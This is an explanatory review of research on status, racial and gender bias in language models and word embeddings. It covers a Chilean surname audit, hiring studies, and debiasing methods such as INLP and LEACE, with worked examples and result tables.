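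One of the Spanish tests relates closely to status because it used names that earlier research had ranked as upper or lower class to represent non-migrants and migrants. The pleasantness of the names' associations did not reliably predict how well the software detected hate speech against migrants. This is weak evidence, because people on Twitter seldom use full names.

The pronoun task may have shown a relationship because it and the WEAT both use words for careers. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with association tests built from the words in each application's test data. The correlations became moderate to high for pronouns but stayed close to zero for hate speech. In *Choose Your Lenses* (2022), a strong correlation in language models disappeared (r² = 0.025) once the two measures used different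 datasets. In *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021), bias in guessing people's occupations from their biographies correlated strongly with some association measures and weakly with others. An association score is therefore most likely to predict bias in an application when both involve the same words, though it may not predict bias even then.

### Elite surnames in Chile

In August 2026, Abdullah X measured forced associations, volunteered inferences and decisions in eight current models. He tested 10 elite Chilean surnames, 10 common ones and 10 rare ones with no particular status. Chilean surnames are useful for this test because surnames in Santiago cluster by wealth and neighbourhood. Each model answered 1,032 prompts, for a total of 8,256 responses.

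The association questions were about the prestige of the person's university and the type of secondary school they attended. For the decisions, Abdullah X invented 192 profiles of people seeking university places, jobs, research fellowships or legal aid. Each profile contained four kinds of relevant evidence, and a fixed formula gave the correct score. The models scored every profile without a name, with an elite surname and with a common surname.

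| Model | Forced association, elite minus common (points) | Elite surnames for which it volunteered a status | Decision score, elite minus common | The same in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 62.1 | 100% | −0.01 | 0.000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 53.6 | 100% | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 41.8 | 75% | −0.07 | −0.002 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 40.8 | 0% | −1.37 | −0.049 |
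| Qwen 3.7 Max | 36.9 | 0% | 0.54 | 0.031 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0 | 0% | −0.03 | −0.021 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.0 | 5% | 0.15 | 0.095 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 6.0 | 0% | −1.27 | −0.034 |

When required to answer, seven of the eight models gave elite surnames significantly more high-status points than common surnames. All eight gave elite surnames significantly more than rare ones, so unfamiliarity does not explain the association.

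The models differed much more when inferring a status was optional. Gemini inferred one for every elite surname and for none of the others. GPT-5.4 Mini showed a strong association when forced to answer, but never inferred a status when it could decline. Using only the forced question would make these two models look fairly similar, and using only the optional question would miss GPT-5.4 Mini's association.

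The decisions hardly changed in any model. The largest clear effect of names was in Qwen and was unrelated to elite status. Qwen scored profiles lower when they had a surname than when they had none, by 2.7 points for elite surnames, 3.3 for common ones and 5.8 for rare ones.

However, the profiles left little room for a surname to matter. The instructions stated how much weight to give each kind of evidence, so scoring was close to arithmetic, and Gemini's ranking of the profiles had a correlation of 0.996 with the correct one. A smaller set of prompts left out the weights but still supplied all the evidence. In that set, no difference between elite and common surnames remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Abdullah X planned to repeat some runs and to try an English-language version, but cancelled both when spending passed a preset limit of $6.75.

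### Testing for the absence of an effect

A result that is not statistically significant doesn't show that there is no effect, because a small or noisy study can miss a real one. An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out every effect large enough to matter. Abdullah X set the limit at 0.10 standard deviations before seeing the results and ran two tests on each model:

1. Is the effect greater than −0.10?
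2. Is the effect less than +0.10?

A model passes only if we can confidently answer yes to both questions. At the usual 5 per cent significance level, this means its 90 per cent confidence interval lies entirely between the two limits.

Five models passed. GPT-5.4 Mini failed even though its estimated effect was only −0.049, because its interval ran from roughly −0.13 to 0.03. GPT-5.4 Nano failed for the same reason. Llama's interval ran from roughly 0.02 to 0.17, so it may slightly favour elite surnames. But this result was only just significant (p = 0.04), and if there were no real effects, at least one of eight models would still reach that level about a third of the time.

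The limit of 0.10 is fairly generous. If scores follow a bell curve and half of applicants pass, a shift of that size changes the pass rate by about 4 percentage points, a larger difference than many résumé audits find. The evidence for Claude and Gemini is much stronger than merely meeting the limit would suggest, because their 95 per cent intervals were less than one score point wide, while the scores had a standard deviation of about 20 points or more.

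### Why eight models are too few for a correlation

Across the eight models, the correlation between the forced association and the decision effect was 0.20. With so few models, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.59 to 0.79, and only a correlation stronger than about 0.71 would have been significant. The result is compatible with no relationship, a strong positive one or a fairly strong negative one.

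Even the sign of the correlation depends on the units. The correlation is 0.20 when effects are measured in raw score points, but DeepSeek and Llama apparently used a much narrower range of scores than the other models. With the standardised effects in the last column of the table, the correlation is about −0.19.

Testing more models might not help much, because when the effects on decisions are all close to zero, there is little variation to explain. The results for individual models are more informative. Gemini and Claude had the strongest associations and mentioned them unprompted for every elite surname, yet the surname made almost no difference to the scores they gave. This is good evidence that a strong association need not affect a decision when a model has plenty of information and clear instructions.

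### When associations did predict decisions

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, found a clear relationship in GPT-4. Their word-association test gives a model two names, such as Julia and Ben, and a list of words about weddings and offices, and tells it to write one of the names after each word. The score is

bias = (share of Julia's words that concern weddings) + (share of Ben's words that concern offices) − 1

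If Julia gets five wedding words and two office words, and Ben gets the reverse, the score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or about 0.43. A perfectly stereotyped answer scores 1 and an even split scores 0.

In the matching decision test, the model writes short profiles of Julia and Ben, then says which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which a workshop on management. Bai and colleagues ran versions of the association and decision tests for 21 stereotypes on eight models. On average, the models showed bias in both tests, but less in their decisions. In the decision test most closely related to status, GPT-4 tended to recommend candidates with White names for an executive post and candidates with Black names for a secretarial one. On an older benchmark of ambiguous questions about social groups, GPT-4 had correctly answered that it lacked enough information 98 per cent of the time. Like GPT-5.4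 Mini, it readily expressed an association when it had to choose but rarely did otherwise.

To connect the tests, Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 complete both the association test and the decision test in a single prompt. The odds of a stereotyped decision were about 2.7 times as high at an association score of 1 as at a score of 0. If the chance were 50 per cent at a score of 0, it would be 73 per cent at a score of 1.

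This may overstate how well associations predict decisions in practice. GPT-4 made the decision with its own list of names and words already in the text, so it may have continued the pattern. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the decision closely mirrors the association test. The model also had to give each person a different role, so it could not treat them equally. When it judged one person at a time and answered yes or no, its decisions were less biased. For example, it approved of female students studying science 91 per cent of the time and humanities 100 per cent of the time.

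The relationship within GPT-4 may not hold across models either. Larger models tended to show more association bias, but decision bias seemed unrelated to model size.

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) used dialect instead of names in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*. They showed tweets in African American English or Standardized American English to language models, including GPT-4, and compared the probabilities the models gave to different occupations for the writer. Some pairs of tweets had the same meaning, such as "I be so happy" and "I am so happy". The models linked jobs such as professor and economist most strongly with Standardized American English, and jobs such as cook and guard most strongly with African American English. Less prestigious jobs tended to have stronger links with African American English, and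 the strength of the link accounted for 19 per cent of the variation in prestige across 65 occupations.

A cue such as dialect can change the status that a model assigns to someone even when nobody mentions race. However, the models had only one tweet from each writer, so choosing a job was itself a kind of forced association. The experiment does not show whether dialect would change a decision about someone with a full work history.

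Hofmann and colleagues also compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained further using human feedback. When the prompt named African Americans, GPT-3.5 linked them with much more favourable adjectives than GPT-3 did, but the adjectives linked with African American English did not clearly change. Post-training that improves a model's answers about a group may therefore leave its response to indirect cues, such as dialect, unchanged.

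### Gaps that disappeared or reversed

One simple account is that a model learns associations from text and applies them when it judges people. Text links White American names with pleasant words more strongly than it links Black American names with them, so if this account is right, models should generally favour applicants with White names.

Gao, Jiang and Yan tested 14 models in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (June 2026). Each model was given 24,024 pairs of profiles for real entry-level vacancies and answered yes or no to a phone interview. The profiles in each pair were identical except that one had a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black name. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, answered yes 2.12 percentage points more often for the White names. An earlier field experiment with large American employers had found a gap of 1.6 points in the same direction.

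Nine of the 13 later models significantly favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, although two of those results would no longer be significant after correction for the number of models. The other four models showed no significant gap.

Many decisions changed with the name, but changes in opposite directions partly cancel out in these averages. GPT-3.5-turbo gave different answers to the two names in 1,396 pairs, favouring the White name in 953 and the Black name in 443. Llama-3.1-8B, which had the largest gap in favour of Black names, gave different answers in 15 per cent of pairs.

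If the corpus alone determined the direction of these gaps, it would have had to change a great deal in about a year. The paper suggests that post-training changed the models' preferences instead, first overcorrecting and then moving towards neutrality. That is plausible, but the models also differ in size and training text, and the audit did not compare any of them before and after post-training. The audit also included only one model from 2023, so it can't show that models from that year generally favoured White names.

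*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared ten newer families of open models before and after post-training. Each model chose between two realistic candidates for the same job, one of whom appeared in eight versions that varied race, gender and age. Post-training raised the rate at which models chose Black candidates by about 1.5 percentage points on average, but the average change was close to zero without Gemma 3 and Granite 4. Gemma 3's gap against Black candidates shrank from 7.1 points to 0.2, while Granite 4 went from a gap of 6.5 points against them to 1.0 in their favour.

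Post-training can therefore remove a racial gap, as it seems to have done in Gemma and Granite, but it doesn't seem to be the general reason newer models lack one. Changes in pretraining text, or in how well models compare qualifications, could also have contributed.

For age, by contrast, post-training made models 3.6 points less likely to choose a candidate over 45 instead of one under 35, and models shifted this way in eight of the ten families. In OLMo, the shift appeared during supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns to imitate example answers. Post-training can create or strengthen a preference, so associations in the corpus are not the only possible source of biased decisions.

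### When many models reject the same person

An applicant rejected because of one model's quirk can apply to an employer that uses a different model, but this helps less if the models reject the same people. Bone and colleagues counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose the competitor more than half the time. If each model independently had an even chance of doing so, about 1 per cent of candidates would be excluded. The base models excluded 5.6 per cent, and the post-trained models excluded 17.3 per cent.

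Most of the increase came from agreement about qualifications. After averaging over race, gender and age, the correlation between models' choices rose by 0.377, while the correlation between their demographic biases rose by only 0.092. Skills, degrees and job titles also explained more of the variation in the post-trained models' choices (16.5 per cent, compared with 9.3 per cent). But the shared bias still affected who was excluded. The exclusion rate was 20.1 per cent in the older group and 14.5 per cent in the younger group.

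Nobody has repeated this analysis with surnames that signal class. If many models shared even a small preference for elite surnames, applicants with common ones could face that bias at every employer, and an audit of any single model would understate the harm.

### How much depends on the test

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) examined whether a question's format can reverse a bias. An earlier study of charitable aid had found that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran sent five current models 40,726 requests about jobs, loans and emergency care. The models rated applicants from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, or ranked four applicants.

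The reversal did not appear, and none of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction. In hiring, Black applicants' ratings were 0.047 points higher than White applicants', with an interval from 0.002 to 0.092. The two groups' rankings barely differed, and a larger follow-up ruled out a hiring penalty as big as the largest one in the charity study. The evidence on rankings for loans and emergency care was too imprecise to rule out a penalty that large.

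When four applications were identical except for the names, the models ranked them equally every time. They did the same when only a hobby or a neighbourhood differed, so the ties do not show special caution about race. When asked separately what these requests were for, the models identified them as tests of fairness or bias 89 per cent of the time. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore hid the comparison among applications of varying quality, which reduced that figure to 2 per cent.

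In these disguised rankings, the applicant listed first gained 0.11 places on average. That is about twice the largest demographic effect on rankings, although the difference could be due to chance. Auditors who usually listed one group first could mistake the effect of position for bias.

Vohra and Ravikiran found that rewording the instructions did not lower Black applicants' scores when they compared the same applications. An initial comparison had shown a drop of 0.32 points because the two groups had seen applications of different quality in that part of the study.

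A change in wording matters more when it tells the model to use the name. Keita and colleagues always supplied the whole résumé, but asked for salary estimates based either "on the name only" or on the entire profile. In the role of an ordinary recruiter, GPT-4o-mini estimated salaries $1,774 higher for men's versions under the name-only instruction and $899 higher under the entire-profile instruction. The name-only instruction widened the gap in eight of the ten combinations of model and recruiter role, and the two exceptions were both Llama. This instruction makes the salary decision close to a forced association, and Keita and colleagues treat it as a stress test rather than as typical use.

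### Differences in design that could reconcile the findings

How much evidence the models had about each person probably explains much of the conflict. As with a credential in the earlier formula, a name should affect a judgement less when there is more evidence about the person. Hofmann and colleagues supplied a single tweet, Bai and colleagues had models invent the profiles, and Abdullah X supplied detailed evidence with a scoring formula. The effects of university prestige also seemed to shrink when an applicant had a strong publication.

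Some later models prefer Black names. The amount of evidence cannot explain this reversal, because giving an association less weight would shrink its effect without changing its direction. The preference must come from something else, such as post-training or associations that the usual tests miss.

Forced choices can also magnify a weak preference. Suppose a model gives a probability of 51 per cent to assigning Ben the management workshop and 49 per cent to assigning it to Julia. If it always picks the more probable answer, Ben gets the workshop every time. The same slight preference might not change a score from 1 to 10 at all, and a model that can declare a tie may do so. Employers do have to choose between people, so this is not just an artefact of testing, but real candidates are seldom as evenly matched as Julia and Ben.

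The studies also differ in their cues and models. A dialect runs through a whole text, while a surname may appear only once. *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* cites an experiment in which GPT-4 favoured Black and Hispanic doctors for several specialties when their applications stated their race, but showed much less bias when only a surname suggested it. Bai et al. and Hofmann et al. tested models that are now several generations old, while the models in the Chilean study are all recent.

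An experiment could separate most of these explanations by giving the same models the Chilean surnames with no evidence, a short profile or a full record. It would ask for either a score or a choice between two people. If evidence reduces the association's influence, the advantage of an elite surname should shrink as the record grows. Models with stronger forced associations should then show more bias mainly when the prompt contains little else about the person.

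## Whether debiasing word embeddings removes the associations

If a link between a surname and high status can bias a decision, deleting the link seems an obvious remedy. Researchers first tried this on word embeddings, in which each word has a single vector that anyone can edit. Nearly all of their experiments concern gender, and they disagree about whether the editing works. Much of the disagreement comes from the word "removed", which can mean at least four things:

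1. The vectors have no projection on a chosen direction, such as the line from "he" to "she".
2. No linear classifier can recover the association from the vectors. A linear classifier multiplies each coordinate by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a cut-off.
3. No method of any kind can recover the association.
4. The association has no effect on a later task, such as sorting job applications.

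A method can succeed in one of these senses and fail in another. Four invented vectors show how:

| | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | −0.6 | 0.7 |
| receptionist | −0.5 | 0.8 |
| engineer | 0.5 | −0.6 |
| mechanic | 0.6 | −0.7 |

Suppose the first coordinate is the gender direction, with "she" at the negative end and "he" at the positive end. Deleting it gives every word a gender projection of zero. But the second coordinate is still 0.7 and 0.8 for the two stereotypically female jobs and −0.6 and −0.7 for the two stereotypically male ones, so a classifier with a cut-off at zero sorts all four correctly. Whether this matters in practice depends on how a later program uses the second coordinate.

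### Deleting a gender direction

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, proposed the best-known method of this kind and applied it to word2vec vectors trained on Google News. It has three steps:

1. Find the direction. They subtracted one vector from the other in ten pairs, such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son". The differences did not all point the same way, partly because some words have other uses ("man the station"). They therefore used principal component analysis, which finds the direction that accounts for as much of the variation as possible, and treated that as the gender direction.
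2. Neutralise. For every word that should have nothing to do with gender, they subtracted the component along this direction and rescaled the vector to a length of 1.
3. Equalise. They adjusted pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that the two vectors differ only in gender, by equal and opposite amounts.

Neutralising alone can leave a word closer to one member of a gendered pair than to the other. If "woman" were (−0.8, 0.6) and "man" were (0.6, 0.8), a neutralised word at (0, 1) would have a dot product of 0.6 with "woman" and 0.8 with "man". Equalising moves the pair to about (−0.71, 0.7) and (0.71, 0.7), which makes both dot products 0.7.

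The method also needs a list of words to leave alone, such as "queen", which should stay female. Bolukbasi and colleagues took 218 gendered words from dictionary definitions, used a classifier to extend the list to 6,449 of the 3 million words and phrases in the embedding, and neutralised the rest.

American crowdworkers judged 150 analogies to "she" and "he" that the embedding had generated. Most of the judges saw a gender stereotype in 19 per cent of the analogies before debiasing and in 6 per cent afterwards. Debiasing changed the embedding's completion of "he is to doctor as she is to" from "nurse" to "physician". Scores on standard tests of word similarity and analogy hardly changed.

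Bolukbasi and colleagues knew that gender could also link two gender-neutral words. "Receptionist" was closer to "softball" than to "football", and they estimated that gender accounted for 67 per cent of its similarity to "softball". After debiasing, "receptionist" was no longer among the five occupations nearest the "softball" end of the line between the two sports, but "bookkeeper" still was. The researchers called the improvement promising but had no way to measure how much indirect bias remained.

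*Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) introduces GN-GloVe, which tries to keep gender out of most of each word's vector during training. It adds two goals to GloVe's training. One pushes known male and female words apart in the last coordinate, so that gender information collects there. The other keeps the remaining coordinates of neutral words at right angles to the gender direction. Users can then drop the last coordinate. Zhao and colleagues report 35 per cent less bias than in ordinary GloVe, and less gender bias in a program that works out whom a pronoun refers to. However, as *Nurse is Closer to Woman than Surgeon?* (2020) points out, the method cannot remove bias from vectors that are already trained.

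### What Gonen and Goldberg recovered

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested both methods for what remained. They measured each word's original bias by its projection on the line between "he" and "she" before debiasing, and left out words that the two methods treat as gendered by definition. They then ran several experiments on the debiased vectors:

- They took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words and had an algorithm divide them into two clusters by position alone. They then checked how well the clusters matched the words' original gender.
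- They trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly biased words and tested it on 4,000 others. The classifier was a support vector machine with a curved boundary, so it was not limited to linear patterns.
- They counted how many of each word's nearest neighbours had originally been male-biased, and correlated this with the word's own original bias.

| | Bolukbasi method: before | Bolukbasi method: after | Ordinary GloVe | GN-GloVe |
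|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters match original gender | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier accuracy on new words | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |
| Correlation with neighbours' bias | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| The same, for professions only | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |

Guessing would give about 50 per cent in the first two rows. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Male and female first names still differed significantly in their closeness to words for careers versus family, mathematics versus the arts, and science versus the arts.

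Gonen and Goldberg's argument has five steps:

1. Both methods treat a word's bias as its projection on a gender direction, and they reduce that projection.
2. This hardly changes how similar most words are to one another.
3. Words with the same stereotype therefore stay close together, and their original gender remains recoverable from their positions.
4. A program trained on biased examples can learn from these groups. A résumé classifier might pick up a preference for men from past hiring decisions and apply it through stereotypically male words, without using any openly gendered word.
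5. The methods therefore mostly hide bias and do not remove it.

The experiments support the first three steps well, although the figures partly reflect the words' ordinary meanings. The most female-biased words included "breastfeeding" and "bra", and a classifier that links those with women has learned what they mean. This objection applies less to the results for professions.

The neighbour measure also has a weakness, because it can count a word as biased even when nothing about gender remains in the word's vector. "Chemist" will always have neighbours such as "physicist", and if those words were originally male-biased, the measure will count "chemist" as male-biased too.

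The fourth step is a prediction, because Gonen and Goldberg did not train a résumé classifier or any other application. Bias in embeddings has often been a poor predictor of bias in the software that uses them, as Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found with hate speech detection. So the experiments show that gender is still recoverable after these methods are applied, but not how much harm the remaining information would do.

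### A proof that projection works

Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019) proved in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* that deleting directions from word embeddings can be equivalent to training on an unbiased corpus. Their proof applies to methods that factorise a table of word associations, as skip-gram and GloVe approximately do. They call a word unbiased with respect to a pair such as "man" and "woman" if its table entries for both words are equal.

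The proof is short. The word's entry for "man" is the dot product of its vector w with the context vector for "man", and likewise for "woman". The two entries are equal exactly when

w · (context vector of "man" − context vector of "woman") = 0

If each context vector is a fixed multiple of the same word's ordinary vector, then a vector w has equal dot products with the context vectors for "man" and "woman" exactly when it is at right angles to the difference between their ordinary vectors. Subtracting w's component along that difference makes the dot products equal. The edited vector is then the one that training would have produced from a table in which the word's entries for "man" and "woman" were equal.

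The result depends on several conditions:

- The vectors must reproduce the table without error. Real embeddings have too few dimensions to do so.
- Context vectors must be multiples of word vectors.
- Nobody may rescale the vectors to a length of 1 before debiasing, because a vector's length carries information about the table.
- The procedure must delete every direction that the chosen word pairs define, not just the main one.
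- The guarantee covers only those pairs. Making "nurse" neutral between "man" and "woman" need not make it neutral between "policeman" and "policewoman".

Bolukbasi and colleagues rescaled their vectors first and deleted only the main direction, so the theorem does not cover their procedure as they applied it. The main direction can also miss much of the variation among gendered pairs. It captured about 48 per cent in *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?* (Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi, 2026), a small study that grew out of a graduate course, while the first ten directions together captured more than 93 per cent. Deleting the main direction brought the average projection of neutral words close to zero in GloVe, word2vec and fastText. As Kresin and colleagues deleted more directions, scores on the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) fell more slowly and sometimes rose again, and words drifted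 further from their original neighbours.

The theorem and the experiments would be compatible even if every condition held, because they concern different senses of removal. In the theorem's unbiased corpus, "nurse" is equally associated with "man" and "woman", but it can still appear near "receptionist" as often as before. Vectors trained on that corpus could therefore form the same clusters. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that the clusters may also survive because debiasing with a handful of gendered word pairs does not erase every trace of gender.

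They also give reasons to be cautious about evidence from the WEAT. Its cosines are comparable only if the words at the two ends of the comparison are equally common, and when each set contains a single word, the effect size is always at its maximum in one direction or the other. They made "door" test as more male than "curtain" by using "masculine" and "feminine", and as more female by using "woman" and "man". Gonen and Goldberg used eight words per set, which makes such extreme results less likely, and their clustering and classifier experiments do not rely on the test.

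### Deleting whatever a classifier finds

People who choose gendered word pairs by hand will miss some of the ways in which vectors encode gender. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, let a classifier find them. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), repeats three steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the attribute, such as whether a word is male-biased or female-biased.
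2. Delete the direction that the classifier used, which makes that classifier useless.
3. Train a new classifier on what is left, and continue until no linear classifier does better than guessing.

In the four-word example, the first round might delete the first coordinate and the second round the second coordinate. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds on GloVe vectors. A linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100 per cent to 54.4 per cent after ten rounds and 49.3 per cent after all 35. Deleting ten directions from hand-picked pairs lowered it only to 80.7 per cent. After the 35 rounds, two clusters no longer matched gender at all, and the three association tests with first names that Gonen and Goldberg had used were no longer significant.

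Neighbourhoods changed less. The correlation between a profession's original bias and that of its neighbours fell only from 0.852 to 0.734.

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) may not need its many rounds. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) removed only the direction between the average male vector and the average female one. This single projection prevented linear classifiers from recovering gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP did, and it changed the vectors less. INLP did better on the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT).

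### Equal averages

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) explains why one projection can be enough. It proves that linear predictors can learn nothing about an attribute from a set of vectors if and only if every group has the same average vector. For gender, this means the male-biased and female-biased words must have the same average vector.

One half of the theorem follows from the scores being linear. A group's average score equals the score of its average vector, so groups with the same average vector have the same average score. Spreading the scores around that average within each group cannot reduce the total error under the usual measures, which penalise mistakes at least in proportion to their size. The predictor therefore does no better than one that ignores the vectors and gives every word the same score.

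LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) gives each group the same average vector while changing the vectors as little as possible. It first rescales the data so that every direction has the same variance and no two are correlated, then deletes the part linked to the attribute, then undoes the rescaling. With two groups, it removes only one direction.

In the four-word example, the average of "nurse" and "receptionist" is (−0.55, 0.75), and the average of "engineer" and "mechanic" is (0.55, −0.65). Deleting the line between them leaves one number for each word, its position at right angles to that line:

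| | Position after erasure |
|---|---|
| nurse | −0.04 |
| engineer | 0.02 |
| mechanic | 0.04 |
| receptionist | 0.10 |

Both groups now average 0.03, and no cut-off separates them perfectly. A logistic regression trained on these numbers would give every word a 50 per cent chance of being in either group. The guarantee applies to predictors trained in this way, but not to every cut-off picked by hand. For example, a cut-off at 0.07 would still sort three of the four words correctly.

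### What other predictors can still recover

A slightly more flexible rule with two cut-offs sorts all four words correctly, because the male jobs lie between 0 and 0.05 and the female jobs lie outside that range.

A small neural network also recovered the gender of 85.0 per cent of words from real vectors after 35 rounds of INLP, but the type of support vector machine that Gonen and Goldberg had used did no better than chance on the same vectors. One nonlinear method's failure is therefore weak evidence that every other method would fail.

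Predictors with many possible answers create another leak. Suppose a program uses LEACE-treated vectors to assign each biography a probability for each of 28 professions. Converting scores into probabilities is nonlinear, so a second classifier given only the 28 probabilities may be able to infer the person's gender. Belrose and colleagues acknowledge this and conjecture that blocking every possible predictor without damaging the vectors is computationally infeasible unless one knows in detail how the data arose. They note that in the worst case, vectors could contain the attribute in encrypted form.

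Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, called nonlinear erasure a largely open problem. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) have since made progress. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, they train a network to minimise a measure of statistical dependence that, in theory, is zero only when the vectors and the attribute are independent. They erased gender from biographies, and race (as signalled by dialect) from tweets, until the best of several nonlinear classifiers was about as accurate as always guessing the larger group. On BERT vectors adapted to the task, the best earlier method left such classifiers 12 to 14 percentage points above that level.

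Erasing gender from vectors produced by BERT made professions noticeably harder to predict. The loss was mild for vectors from a newer DeepSeek model, provided the method was also given the correct professions. Akbari and colleagues conclude that the loss partly reflects how a particular model entangles gender with profession. However, their evidence of complete erasure is only that the classifiers they tested failed to recover gender, and a stronger one might succeed.

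Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, describe a method that would, under two conditions, prevent any classifier from recovering a person's gender. One network compresses each vector into a code, and a second rebuilds the vector from the code and the person's gender. If the rebuilding is perfect and the code is independent of gender, the code contains no information about gender and retains everything else. Training may not meet these conditions, though Simai and colleagues report better results than Akbari's method on biographies. More importantly, the proof assumes that gender is independent of all the information worth keeping. Simai and colleagues write that when the two are related, no method can perfectly erase gender and preserve that information.

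### Whether a later task becomes fairer

The biographies also provide the best evidence of how erasure affects a later task, in this case predicting a person's profession from a short online biography. For each profession, researchers compare how often the classifier correctly identifies the women and the men who have it, then combine the differences into one figure, called the gap. A gap of 0.2 means a typical difference of about 20 percentage points.

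| BERT vectors | Accuracy | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|
| Before INLP | 80.9% | 0.184 |
| After INLP | 75.2% | 0.095 |
| Before LEACE | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| After LEACE | 77.3% | 0.084 |
| After LEACE, with the profession classifier refitted | 78.1% | 0.158 |

Both methods roughly halved the gap, so erasure can make a later task fairer even when some nonlinear predictors could still recover gender. The result is better than one might expect from Gonen and Goldberg's argument, although the biography experiments used newer erasure methods than the ones they criticised.

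In the last row, Belrose and colleagues refitted the profession classifier to the erased vectors, and most of the gap returned. This is consistent with the guarantee, which applies to all the biographies taken together. Gender can still be recoverable among nurses alone or surgeons alone, and a refitted classifier might use that. Ravfogel and colleagues had anticipated this problem, so in each round they trained the gender classifier on one randomly chosen profession, to remove gender from the vectors within each profession as well.

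### The cost in useful information

Erasure also removes any useful information that overlaps with the attribute. Suppose the second coordinate in the four-word example mainly reflects whether a job involves working with people or with machines. Before erasure, "nurse" is 0.14 from "receptionist" and 1.70 from "engineer". Afterwards it is still 0.14 from "receptionist" but only 0.06 from "engineer", so a search for jobs similar to nursing would return engineering first. Equalising the averages has removed most of the distinction between working with people and working with machines, along with the difference between women and men.

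Word vectors have hundreds of coordinates, and losing a few may do no harm. After 35 rounds of INLP, the correlation between GloVe's word similarities and people's judgements rose from 0.373 to 0.489. Some losses do cause harm, though. Dev, Li and colleagues (2020) object in *OSCaR* that deleting gender also changes how "pregnant" relates to "female" and "mother". They instead adjust the vectors so that two concepts, such as gender and occupation, are at right angles, which breaks the link between them but keeps both concepts.

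Removing an attribute lowers accuracy more when the attribute is more closely tied to the task. Ravfogel and colleagues showed this by training a classifier to predict whether tweets were happy or sad, with equal numbers of tweets in African American and Standardized American English. When half of the happy tweets were in African American English, INLP lowered accuracy only from 76 to 75 per cent. When 80 per cent were, it lowered accuracy from 84 to 67 per cent. The classifier had gained some of the lost accuracy by using dialect as a shortcut, but 67 per cent is also well below the 75 per cent it reached after INLP on the balanced data.

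He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that part of this conflict is unavoidable. Their theorem applies directly to status and competence. Suppose 70 per cent of high-status applicants and 40 per cent of low-status applicants are qualified, and a linear score gives qualified people 1 point and unqualified people 0. The group averages are 0.7 and 0.4. Once LEACE has equalised the average vectors, every linear score must have the same average in both groups. If the score still separates qualified from unqualified people by 1 point, it can do so only by giving high-status applicants 0.3 points less than equally qualified low-status ones. In general,

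penalty = (share qualified in the high-status group − share qualified in the low-status group) × (points gained by being qualified)

This penalty would itself be a status bias in the opposite direction. The alternative is a score that carries no linear information about qualifications. Some people would accept the penalty as compensation if they thought the difference in qualifications came from unequal opportunities, or that the records exaggerated it. Compensating applicants needs a separate defence from the claim that erasure makes a judgement neutral.

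He and colleagues propose to equalise the averages separately among qualified and unqualified people. Their method, a variant of LEACE, leaves status predictable only to the extent that qualifications predict it. They tested it on photographs of faces and on chest X-rays, where the attribute to hide was a chest tube and the task was to detect a collapsed lung. It recovered most of the accuracy that linear predictors had lost under LEACE, with about as much leakage of the hidden attribute within each diagnosis. However, fitting the method requires correct labels for the task. Radiologists can supply these for collapsed lungs, but employers have no comparably reliable record of which past applicants were competent.

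### Status has no "he" and "she"

None of these studies removed status associations. The early methods relied on several features of gender that status lacks. English has dozens of word pairs that differ in little except gender, but words that differ in status, such as "surgeon" and "porter", also differ in the education and daily work they imply. "Rich" and "poor" are opposites, but they describe wealth, which only partly matches what people consider upper class. Removing the direction between them would probably leave much of the information about class in the embeddings.

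Race and status are also hard to separate. When Bolukbasi and colleagues projected occupations onto a line from "minorities" to "whites", the words nearest "whites" included "parliamentarian", "chancellor" and "lawyer", and those nearest "minorities" included "butler" and "footballer". Deleting this racial direction would also delete some information about occupational rank, but would leave status differences among people of the same race.

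Status is graded, but this is a smaller obstacle because LEACE also works with numerical attributes. It makes every coordinate's covariance with the attribute zero, so no linear regression can predict the attribute with lower squared error than always guessing its average. INLP extends to numerical attributes in a similar way. A researcher could therefore score each occupation on a socio-economic index and erase that score from the vectors, though the result would depend on the index.

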